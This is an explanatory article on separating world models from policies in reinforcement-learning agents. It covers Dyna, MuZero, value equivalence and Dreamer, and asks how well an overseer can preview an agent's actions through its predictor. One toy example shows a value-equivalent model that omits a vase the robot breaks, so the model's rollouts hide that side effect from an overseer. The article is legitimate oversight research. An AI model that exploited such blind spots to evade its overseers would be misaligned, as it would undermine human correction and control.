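# Separating the world model from the policy as an alignment design choice

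## Predicting and acting: what can be separated

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings and takes actions that change them. Doing this well requires both prediction (what would happen if a robot's arm moved left?) and choice (should it move left?). Some engineers build a *world model* to predict and a separate *policy* to choose. Others train a single network to do both, and many designs fall in between.

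People who work on AI safety care about the difference between predicting and acting because a predictor looks easier to supervise than an actor. A person can ask a predictor questions and check its answers against events, and the predictor takes no action in the meantime. It is unclear whether real agents can be divided this neatly, partly because "separate" can mean at least six different things.

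### The parts of an agent

A household robot has one job, to carry a dirty mug from the kitchen table to the dishwasher. The *state*, s, is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, including the positions of the arm, the mug, the dishwasher door and the cat. An *action*, a, is a command to the motors. The *reward*, r, is a number that the designers attach to events, say 1 when the mug reaches the rack, −1 when it breaks and 0 otherwise. The policy maps the robot's situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s.

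The standard formal frame for all this is the *Markov decision process*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, builds it from a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. To these come the dynamics p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the present state already contains everything in the past that could help predict the next one. The agent's objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards, or return:

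G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The *value function* V(s) estimates the return the robot can expect from state s onward. When the robot is holding a mug just above the rack, it has received no reward yet, but that state has a high value.

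A world model is a learned approximation of the kitchen's dynamics, often with a *reward model* attached that predicts the immediate reward. The robot's cameras cannot capture the full state, such as the inside of a closed dishwasher, so many systems compress recent observations into a *latent state*, an internal vector that represents the situation, and predict how that vector will change. A world model that takes a proposed action as input is an *action-conditioned predictor*. Feeding its predictions back into it produces a *rollout*, a sequence of imagined steps; Oh reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. A *planner* compares rollouts and picks an action. For example, the arm might swing over the cat in one rollout and go around it in another. The planner adds up the predicted rewards in each rollout and uses the value function to estimate the rewards after the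 last imagined step.

One equation shows where predicting and choosing meet. Under the best possible policy, values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E is the average over next states, weighted by their probabilities p(s′ | s, a). Taking the maximum selects an action, while computing the average requires predicting its outcomes. A robot with a value function but no world model cannot compute the right-hand side, because it can score every arrangement of the kitchen but cannot predict which motor command leads to which arrangement. To choose an action, it needs either a world model or a score Q(s, a) learned directly for each pair of state and action. That score combines prediction and preference in a single number.

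### With a model and without one

An agent is *model-free* if it learns such scores, or learns its policy directly, by trial and error. The robot drops mugs until its policy improves, and no part of it predicts what the kitchen will look like in five seconds. This approach works but needs a lot of experience. Murphy gives the example of OpenAI's robot hand, which needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

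Agents with a world model can use it at the moment of acting. The robot searches over possible futures, executes the first action of the best one, looks at the result and searches again. Murphy calls this decision-time planning. Engineers can train the model on data without rewards and then plan for any reward function, so a robot that has learned how mugs behave can switch from clearing tables to laying them. But the search can be slow. With only ten actions to choose from, looking ten steps ahead means ten billion action sequences. Practical planners therefore sample sequences, and many use a *policy prior*, a learned guess at good actions, to choose where to search first. AlphaZero, the program that plays chess, Go and shogi at expert level, uses a policy prior to narrow its search and a value function to cut it short.

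The alternative is background planning, in which a policy is trained in advance on rollouts from the world model. At run time the policy acts alone, which is fast. The world model may have shaped all of the robot's learned behavior, but it plays no part in choosing the arm's next movement.

### A short history

The idea is older than the machines. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), suggested that people and animals have in their heads a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of what they could do in it, which lets them test options and prepare for dangers ahead of time. His example was a person who designs a bridge in the mind instead of building one bridge after another and sending trains across. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a network that predicted a controller's inputs with a second network that acted, work that he recounts in *On Learning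 to Think* (2015). Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture dates from the same year and mixes real with imagined experience. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tried it on a maze of 6 by 9 squares. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent generally had the shortest route by its fourth trip. The modern revival starts with Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, who divided an agent into a vision module that compresses each video frame into a short vector, a memory module that predicts the next vector, and a tiny controller that acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this division, with a distinct loss for each part, as the pattern that later systems inherit and modify. (A *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce.)

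### Six senses of separation

A world model can be separate from a policy in several ways, and an engineer can build in some of them without the others. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent looks like a clear case of separation, but the same distinctions apply to it.

1. *Callable interface*: a person can hand the world model a situation and a proposed action and get a prediction back, without letting the agent act.
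2. *Prediction-only objective*: the world model's training loss measures how well it predicts the environment and nothing else.
3. *Stop-gradient*: training the policy leaves the world model unchanged. Networks usually learn by passing an error signal, the gradient, backward through their weights, and a stop-gradient is a barrier to that signal.
4. *Disjoint weights*: no adjustable number inside the system belongs to both components.
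5. *Independent data*: the policy did not choose the experience on which the world model trained.
6. *Actions computed through the model*: the agent acts by comparing predicted consequences, so a different prediction could have produced a different action.

Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing experiment comes close to having the first five. They collected 10,000 runs from a policy that steered at random, then trained the vision module to reconstruct frames and the memory module to predict what came next. Neither module received a reward. They then fitted the controller by evolutionary search, which tries variations and keeps the ones that score well, so no gradient from the driving task changed the other two modules. Anyone can run the memory module forward with actions they choose and watch a simulated race.

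The agent lacks the sixth property. It simulates no futures while driving, so it never compares the consequences of braking with those of not braking. The controller is a single linear formula that takes the compressed frame and the memory module's hidden state and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. The world model helps the agent drive by supplying useful features. The same kind of controller averaged 632 points with the compressed frame alone and 906, enough to solve the task, with the hidden state added.

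The controller has 867 of this agent's roughly 4.8 million weights. If "policy" means the whole map from camera image to action, the policy also uses the weights of the vision and memory modules, and only its last layer, the controller, is separate.

Disjoint weights and a stop-gradient are easy to confuse, but Schmidhuber's 1990 systems illustrate the difference. The predictor and the controller fed into each other, and the error signal passed back through the predictor to the controller while the predictor's own weights stayed fixed. If he had unfrozen those weights, the two networks would still have shared none, but training for reward would have changed the predictor. The game-playing system MuZero is roughly like the unfrozen version, since one loss trains its predictor, value function and policy together.

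A world model with its own weights and its own predictive objective can still miss parts of the environment that the policy doesn't visit, as happened in Dyna. In the version with an explicit policy, separate learning processes update the policy, the evaluation function and the world model. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes its execution as "fully reactive", with no planning between perception and action. But the world model learns only from the steps the policy actually takes. In one experiment, Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn a long route through a maze, then opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps without disturbing the old route. Only the version with a bonus for trying actions it had long neglected found the shortcut. The other two kept to the long route, so their world models never received data showing that the shortcut existed.

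Current robotics mixes the properties more freely. A *world action model* is a system that couples the prediction of future video with the generation of robot actions. Robot builders traditionally trained the world model apart and let a small policy read its latent state, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports, but the field has moved to joint designs in which one network outputs future frames and actions together. Such a network learns p(o′, a | h, g), the joint probability of the next observation o′ and the action a, given the history h and the goal g. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, there are two ways to factor it:

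- p(a | h, g) · p(o′ | h, a, g), which is a policy followed by an action-conditioned predictor;
- p(o′ | h, g) · p(a | h, o′, g), which predicts the future and then works backward to the action that would bring it about.

The two products are mathematically equal, but they are very different for someone overseeing the robot. In the version that starts from the future, the predictor receives the goal but never a proposed action. The future it generates already contains the choice of action, which means that much of the policy is inside the part called the "world model". A kitchen robot of this kind can display a video of the mug arriving in the rack, and its actions do follow from the video. But nobody can use the predictor to find out what would happen if the arm swung over the cat, because it doesn't take an action as input.

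Other designs separate prediction from action in some respects but not others. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, as *HWAM* (2026) describes it, has a forward-dynamics mode, which predicts the result of an action, and a policy mode, which produces video and action jointly. The predictor can therefore be called on its own, even though it shares weights with the policy. *iWAM* (2026) presents nearly the reverse, with a frozen video model and an action model that has its own weights. At run time, the action model reads the video model's internal activations after a single pass, and the system never generates the predicted future. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) considers this the main limitation of the whole approach, because the policy receives a latent feature from the predictor instead of a visible plan. Some joint systems go further and use video prediction only to aid training.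 *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) describes models whose video branch is trained as usual but never has to generate a future once the robot is deployed.

Giving an existing agent a world model it can call does not ensure that the agent will use it to choose actions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could consult a simulator before acting, and found hesitation, over-analysis and misreadings of the simulated results. Those agents date from the start of 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better, but even an improved agent could have a simulator available and choose its actions some other way.

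Language models are an extreme case. Murphy observes that when developers train one further by reinforcement learning on text it has generated, the policy and the world model are the same model. Oh distinguishes *explicit* world models, which expose a dynamics function that can produce rollouts, from *implicit* ones, which hold predictive regularities in their representations but have no standalone dynamics function. An agent may well contain an implicit world model, but claiming that it is separate from the policy, in any of the six senses, requires further evidence.

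### Three hopes and a doubt

Advocates of separating the world model from the policy hope for three benefits. An overseer could run the world model to preview the consequences of a proposed action, and stop the system before it acts. Researchers could learn what the system knows about the world by studying the one component built to hold that knowledge. They could also look for the system's goal in the smaller part that remains once that knowledge is set aside.

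These hopes depend on different properties. A preview requires a callable interface and a robot whose actions match the plan on display. That match is most credible when the robot computes its actions through the model. The search for the goal requires a world model with no goal encoded in it, so the prediction-only objective and the stop-gradient matter more there.

The doubt concerns *end-to-end training*, in which engineers adjust all the components together to reduce one combined loss. They have good reason to do this, because a world model trained on prediction alone can use its limited capacity on the wrong things. Murphy describes how a model that predicts images may concentrate on background pixels, because getting those right reduces the error more than getting a small moving object right. The kitchen robot's model, for example, might predict the wallpaper well and the mug poorly.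 Researchers call this objective mismatch, and one obvious remedy is to let the policy's objective shape the predictor. But training then puts less pressure on the predictor to be accurate about things the policy does not use, and these may include things an overseer cares about, such as the cat if the reward function never mentions it.

A world model can also learn the policy's behaviour. Ha and Schmidhuber expected this in 2018 and regarded it as an advantage. For harder tasks, they proposed alternating between collecting experience with the current controller and retraining the world model on that experience. The world model would predict the agent's next action as well as the next observation and reward, and so would learn to imitate the controller. Once the agent can walk, they wrote, the large world model can absorb that skill and leave the small controller free to learn something else.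 An overseer who inspected such a world model to see what it had learned about the environment would also find much of the policy in it.

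## MuZero: a model trained to serve the planner

The best-known product of end-to-end training is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead of the perfect game simulator that AlphaZero used. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, outscoring the previous best program, which was model-free, on 42 of them.

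MuZero is a strong planner built around a world model, but its training doesn't reward that model for predicting what the board or screen will look like. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee an agent through its world model.

### Three functions and a search

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

- The *representation function* h turns recent observations into a latent state: z₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
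- The *dynamics function* g takes a latent state and a proposed action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state: (rₖ, zₖ) = g(zₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The *prediction function* f reads a latent state and outputs a policy prior and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ).

To simulate three moves, the program applies h once and g three times. None of the functions turns a latent state back into a picture, so a rollout is a list of vectors, each with a reward, a value and action probabilities attached.

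The planner is a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of imagined situations from the present one, the root. Each simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every latent state z it takes the action with the highest score:

Q(z, a) + c · P(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Here Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after action a, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy prior, N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried action a at z, N(z) is the total for all actions at z, and c is a number close to 1.25. The search tends to choose an action if it has done well so far, or if the prior favours it and the search has seldom tried it. When the search reaches an action that the tree doesn't yet contain, g computes the new latent state, and f computes its prior and value. The program then uses this value and the rewards along the path to update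 each Q and N on the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples a move, favouring those the search visited most.

The prior has a firm grip on this process. Suppose there are two actions, with priors of 99 and 1 percent, and the favourite's Q stays at 0.5. The other action starts with a Q of 0, and by the formula the search would need about 1,600 simulations to try it even once, twice the budget for a move in chess. (In training on board games, random noise at the root loosens the grip.)

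MuZero's search uses the rules of the game only at the root, where it excludes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree it can consider illegal moves, although the prior soon learns to give them little weight. A rollout can also continue past the end of the game.

### One loss for everything

Training takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its starting point with h and applies g five times, using the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the network's outputs with targets, and adds up the errors:

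L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(Gₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The target for the predicted reward rₖ is uₖ, the reward the agent actually received. The target for the value vₖ is Gₖ, which in Atari adds up the real rewards of the next several steps and the search's estimate of what comes after them, and in board games is the final result. The target for the prior pₖ is πₖ, the share of visits each action received when the agent searched at that point. The last term penalises large weights θ.

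No term in this loss compares the latent state zₖ with what the agent observed k steps later. The error signal from all three targets is backpropagated through f, g and h, so training adjusts the dynamics function partly to improve predictions of good moves. The policy also shapes the model through the training data, because the agent's own search chose the recorded actions.

Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero this way to avoid a potential weakness in the classical approach, which first learns a representation, then learns a model that predicts how the representation will change, and then plans with that model. They call this "tripartite separation" "potentially problematic" because the agent cannot adjust its representation or its model to make planning work, and modelling errors may compound as the planner looks further ahead. MuZero's internal state, they write, "has no semantics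 of environment state attached to it", so the agent can invent whatever internal rules make planning most accurate. DeepMind (2020) illustrated the idea by noting that it is more useful to know that umbrellas keep people dry than to model where each raindrop will fall.

MuZero uses its world model to choose actions, so different predicted rewards would lead to different moves. But the model has no prediction-only objective, no stop-gradient and no independent data. This is nearly the opposite of Ha and Schmidhuber's car racer, whose world model had a purely predictive objective but took no part in comparing actions. MuZero's model has a callable interface of a sort, since anyone can feed an action to its dynamics function g, but the output is a vector and a few numbers, all of which concern reward or the choice of moves.

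### Value equivalence

What does such a model have to get right? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal answer. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The *Bellman operator* T_π looks one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The average runs over the actions that π might choose in s and the states s′ that might follow. A learned model has its own reward function and its own dynamics, and therefore its own operator, T̃_π. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

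T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

The definition requires only that a planner limited to those policies and functions get the same numbers from the model as from the real environment.

Every policy or function added to the sets can rule out some models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains. Grimm and colleagues argue that designers should use much smaller sets when a model's capacity is limited. On a small maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, they compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. The value-trained models led to better policies, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues also proved an exact form of objective mismatch, in which the available model that makes the observed transitions most probable can fail to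 be value equivalent even when a value-equivalent model is available.

In a second paper, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose a set of functions. If a planner applies T_π over and over, the result converges to the policy's true value function v_π from any starting point. So they required only that the values come out right in the end. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies Π if

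ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value that the policy would have if the model were the real world. Even when Π contains every possible policy, many different models can pass this test, and an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the environment.

Such a model can still be wrong about what happens. Grimm and colleagues drew one at random for a maze of four rooms and plotted the paths that an optimal policy would take in the model. The paths contained many diagonal moves, which the real maze does not allow. The model's errors cancel out, so every policy has the right value despite these impossible moves.

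### The missing vase

A small example shows what this means for an overseer. A robot moves around a ring of ten positions, one position at a time, in either direction. A vase stands at position 4, and the robot breaks it if it passes. The vase is either intact or broken, so the environment has 20 states. The robot starts at position 1 and receives a reward of 1 on reaching position 6, where the task ends. The vase affects neither the robot's reward nor its movement.

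Now give the robot a model with ten states, one for each position, and no vase. For any policy that goes by position x alone, and any function v of position alone, the true one-step lookahead is

(T_π v)(x, vase) = Σₐ π(a | x) [ r(x, a) + γ v(x′) ],

where x′ is the position that follows x after action a. The vase appears on the left but nowhere on the right. The ten-state model computes the same right-hand side, so it is exactly value equivalent to the 20-state truth for these policies and functions, and its values for the policies are exact too.

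Both routes from 1 to 6 take five moves, but one breaks the vase. With γ at 0.99, each has a value of 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, in the model and in reality. An overseer who inspects the model's rollouts will find two equally good routes and no sign that one of them breaks the vase. If the goal were at position 5, that route would be shorter, and the planner would choose it every time.

More data will not help, because the model has no errors to correct. A 20-state model could do just as badly. It would need to specify the probability that the vase is broken after each of the 40 state-action pairs, and value equivalence does not constrain any of these probabilities. In the model, the vase could mend itself each time the robot turned round. A general result in Grimm and colleagues' 2021 paper covers this case. If the state splits into two parts, and the values of all the policies considered depend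 on only one of them, a properly value-equivalent model may assign any dynamics to the other. Their example of the ignored part is the background of an image.

The guarantee does not cover policies that respond to the state of the vase. An overseer might want the robot to turn back whenever it finds the vase broken, for example. The value of that policy depends on the vase, and the ten-state model cannot even express the policy.

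MuZero's latent state might still represent the vase, since value equivalence doesn't require the model to omit it and a large network may keep information it doesn't use. But the training objective gives an overseer no reason to rely on finding that information, and whether researchers can decode it from latent states is an empirical question discussed later.

A model would have to track the vase if the agent's values left only one possible model of the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) works out when this happens. In a finite, deterministic environment, one reward function is enough, provided that no two states have both the same reward and the same value. In a stochastic environment, there must be at least as many goals as states. The vase example fails both tests if every goal concerns position, because "position 3, vase intact" and "position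 3, vase broken" have the same reward and the same value. Adding more position goals would not separate these states, but a single reward function that gave each of the 20 states a slightly different number would.

The same researchers also found that an agent's values can encode information that isn't in its rewards. They trained an agent to move a simulated two-joint arm to four target positions. The model they recovered from its values was also accurate about the arm's velocity, although no reward depended on velocity. This is probably because velocity determines where the arm will be next. By the same logic, a value-trained model would have to track a vase if its shards would block the robot's path. The side effects most likely to be missing from the model are those that never interfere with the agent's own task.

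### What MuZero's model gets right in practice

Value equivalence describes what a perfectly trained model would achieve. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021, for a simplified version of MuZero's loss and under a smoothness assumption, that reducing the loss also reduces the model's error in proper value equivalence, but only for the *behaviour policy*, the one the agent is currently following. The guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy. Even the ring has 1,024 of these, since a policy picks one of two directions at each of ten positions. When Grimm and colleagues added value functions from the agent's past policies to the loss, the median Atari score rose.

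He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how inaccurate trained MuZero models are. They used three environments without randomness: Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, saving the networks at many points during training. To test a model, they took a state and a sequence of actions, summed the discounted rewards the model predicted, and compared the total with the one the real environment would give.

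The first test used the easiest case, the agent's own behaviour policy. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened to the limit used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

In the next test, He and colleagues took every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and throughout training. The pattern seemed to grow clearer as training went on, possibly because the behaviour policy was becoming more deterministic.

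No sensible policy would choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the stronger policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

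To test how this affects planning, He et al. ran tree search in the learned model and, for comparison, in the true environment, using either the policy prior or a uniform prior that favoured no action. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts so that the results would depend on the model itself.

| Environment | Search without the policy prior | Search with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
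| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, far below search in the true environment | Improves on the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Improves on the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Does not beat the prior alone |

Besides saving time, the prior kept the planner in the region where the model was reliable. In Cart Pole, the imagined paths that the prior guided had smaller prediction errors than those that free search explored. The authors speculate that MuZero may succeed less because it plans with an accurate model than because the model gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies.

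Their search was a harsher test than MuZero's normal use because it also removed the value network. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the complete MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times its search time in training, it performed as well as a search using AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In Atari, though, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

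The second and third of He's experiments matter most for oversight. A person judging a policy before the agent follows it will ask what would happen if the robot took the other route or worked more cautiously. These questions concern action sequences that the behaviour policy rarely or never produces, for which MuZero's model is least accurate. The model would also be much more accurate about the agent's plan than about a safer alternative, so its errors might make the unfamiliar policy look better or worse than it is. He and colleagues tested predictions of reward, which the loss trains directly. There is little reason to expect better predictions of quantities that the loss does not train at all.

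He and colleagues write that their conclusions do not carry over directly to other agents with learned models, and certainly not to those that add further training losses. Their three environments are also small and have no randomness. More fundamentally, they tested no model trained to predict observations. Any learned model tends to be weak where it has no data, as the unnoticed shortcut in Sutton's maze showed, so the experiments can't establish how much of the weakness comes from training on value. They hypothesise that a model trained to reconstruct observations would generalise better when data is scarce, because it would get a richer training signal.

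### Repairing the loss

Value-aware losses have a separate fault when the model is *stochastic*, meaning that it assigns probabilities to possible next states. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the usual losses can then be lower for a wrong model than for the right one.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. Training draws one outcome from the model and one from the environment, and the loss is the squared difference between their values. A perfect model draws independently of the environment, so the two values differ half the time and the average loss is 0.5. A false model that always predicts a state worth 0.4 has a lower average loss, (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, although the true average value is 0.5. In general, the loss contains the variance of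 the model's own predictions as an extra term, and training reduces that variance by making the model overconfident.

Voelcker and colleagues propose drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, the perfect model's loss falls to 0.25, while the false model, which has no variance, stays at 0.26. This corrects the model, but MuZero's loss also biases the value function in a similar way, even with a perfect stochastic model, so they recommend training the value function with an ordinary model-free or model-based loss instead. They tested the correction on seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies. It clearly improved results with the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks.

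The original MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic and outputs a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give exactly the right expected value one step ahead even when the environment is random. This helps the planner, but it can hide risks from an overseer. If a robot has a one-in-ten chance of slipping on a wet floor, such a model can replace the two outcomes with one latent state whose value is their average, and the rollout then gives no sign that the robot might fall.

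A corrected loss of this kind makes values more accurate, but the model still leaves out the vase. Many of MuZero's descendants add an auxiliary loss that is closer to prediction, because it pulls the imagined latent state toward the encoding of what the agent observed next. Voelcker and colleagues needed one to get beyond trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. This loss ties the model to real events, but only to the features that the encoder keeps.

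The newest evidence suggests that even this much prediction can hurt planning. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, trained agents from fixed recordings to reach any goal state on request. In this setting, the value of a state depends only on how many steps away the goal is, which the recordings supply. They trained the latent dynamics only on this distance, so an imagined state counts as correct if it is the right distance from the goal. On the ring, positions 4 and 8 are both two steps from position 6, so the model could confuse them when planning for that goal, though it would need to distinguish them for other goals. On 17 datasets that gave the agent the state directly, their agents had an average success rate of 63.2 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for the strongest comparable model-free method. On 13 image datasets, the rates were 37.6 and 27.5 percent.

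A new planner and a new kind of policy contributed to those gains, so a narrower comparison is more informative. When Hu and Xu added a loss for predicting the next latent state, prediction error fell by orders of magnitude, but the success rate fell too. Voelcker's humanoid agents, by contrast, needed such a loss. One plausible reason is that they had to learn their value function from scratch while the model was training on it, whereas recordings gave Hu and Xu exact value targets from the start. If so, the prediction loss helps the planner most early in training, while its value estimates are still poor, and a developer who wants the model to stay accurate after that may have to accept a weaker agent.

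## Dreamer: a policy trained inside a predictor

The Dreamer series is the best evidence that an agent can perform well without policy training changing its world model. The first version appeared in 2019, within weeks of MuZero, and both systems predict the future in a latent space. But Dreamer trains its world model mainly to reproduce what the agent observes, then trains a policy on the model's rollouts while the model stays fixed. Later versions separate the two in different places, and Dreamer 4, from September 2025, puts the predictor and most of the policy in one network.

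### How the predictor learns

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly updates its world model on recordings of past experience, updates its policy (the *actor*) and value function (the *critic*) on imagined rollouts, and acts in the real environment to make new recordings. The world model, actor and critic have separate weights.

As Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues explain in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the latent state in the second version, DreamerV2, has two parts: a memory h of what has happened so far and a description z of the present moment. At each step the world model computes three things:

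- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which updates the memory with the last action;
- zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ), a description that uses the current image xₜ;
- ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ), a prediction of that description without the image.

A decoder then reconstructs the image from the latent state, and two smaller networks predict the reward rₜ and a discount γₜ, which is zero if the episode has ended. The loss is

L = Σₜ [ −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(γₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL(q ‖ p) ]

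The first three terms shrink as the model gives higher probability to the image, reward and discount that occurred. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction made without the image is from the description that uses it. Once that gap is small, the model can run without a camera by using ẑ in place of z. Both z and ẑ are drawn at random, so repeated rollouts, unlike MuZero's, can show the kitchen robot slipping on a wet floor in some and not in others.

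The network could also reduce the gap between its predictions and descriptions by making the descriptions vaguer. DreamerV2 therefore adjusts the prediction toward the description four times as strongly as it adjusts the description toward the prediction.

This loss encourages the model to represent the vase from the ring example even if the reward function leaves it out, because a model that confuses a broken vase with an intact one will reconstruct the image badly. The effect is weaker for small objects. DreamerV2 shrinks each Atari screen to 64 by 64 pixels, so a one-pixel object makes up only 1/4,096 of the picture. The ball in Video Pinball is that small, and this was the one game where DreamerV2 clearly fell behind its model-free rivals. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss provided too weak a training signal for the model to track the ball.

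### How the policy learns

The actor's training starts from a latent state in the recordings. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and its reward, and they repeat this for 15 steps without generating any images. This takes so little computation that DreamerV2 learned each game from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs.

The critic estimates the rewards that lie beyond the 15 steps. For each imagined state, Dreamer computes a target

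Vₜ = rₜ + γₜ [ (1 − λ) v(ẑₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁ ]

where v is the critic's estimate and the last target in the rollout is simply v. With λ at 0.95, the target relies mostly on imagined rewards and a little on the critic at every step. The critic learns to predict this target, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise it.

The world model's weights stay fixed during these updates, but the actor can still learn from the model's internal computations. The first version of Dreamer calculates how a small change in each action would alter the imagined states that follow, and through them the value. The error signal passes back through the world model to the actor and changes only the actor, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 systems. DreamerV2 does the same for robot control. For Atari, it uses a simpler rule called Reinforce, which makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic estimated.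 This rule doesn't require passing a signal back through the model.

Dreamer alternates between updating its world model and updating its actor and critic within one loop, but it has no combined loss like MuZero's. Descriptions of it can therefore seem to conflict. Oh describes it as trained end-to-end by jointly optimising the world model, actor and critic, while Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV2's world model as trained separately from the policy. The policy influences the world model mainly through the data it collects, so a Dreamer agent could miss a new shortcut, as Sutton's Dyna agents did.

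When a trained Dreamer acts, it encodes the latest image and samples an action from the actor, without any search. Hafner and colleagues had good reason to drop the planner used by an earlier agent, PlaNet. PlaNet learned the same world model but planned with it at every step, counting only the rewards within its planning horizon. After five million steps on 20 simulated control tasks, PlaNet averaged 332 points and Dreamer averaged 823. The best model-free agent averaged 786 after 100 million steps.

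### Which signals the world model needs

In an *ablation*, researchers remove part of a system and retrain it to test what that part contributes. Hafner and colleagues used stop-gradients to remove DreamerV2's training signals one at a time on 55 Atari games. When they stopped the reward signal, the reward model still learned to predict rewards from the latent state, but it could no longer influence what the latent state contained. Scores rose on 15 games, fell on 22 and stayed within 5 percent on 18. When they stopped the image signal instead, scores rose on 3 games, fell on 51 and tied on 1.

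Hafner and colleagues prefer to divide each score by the human world record, cap it at 1 and average over the games. On this measure, the full agent scored 0.25, the agent without reward gradients 0.24 and the agent without image gradients 0.01. Removing reward gradients had a larger effect on the average relative to a professional player, which fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but they warn that a few games dominate that measure. They suggest that a latent state not shaped by past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which would explain why 15 games improved without reward gradients.

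In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reconstruction gradients or the gradients from predicting rewards and values. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. After 200 million steps on Atari, DreamerV3's median score was 830 percent of a professional player's, compared with 693 percent for MuZero. These results suggest that a world model trained mainly on observations can support very strong play.

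That ablation also shows that the barrier is incomplete in DreamerV3. Stopping value gradients can only matter if they reach the latent state, which they didn't in the first two versions. They probably reach it through a loss that DreamerV3 adds to train the critic on recorded experience as well as on rollouts. The published equations list only the critic's own weights under this loss, so a reader who relied on them would conclude that value gradients don't reach the world model.

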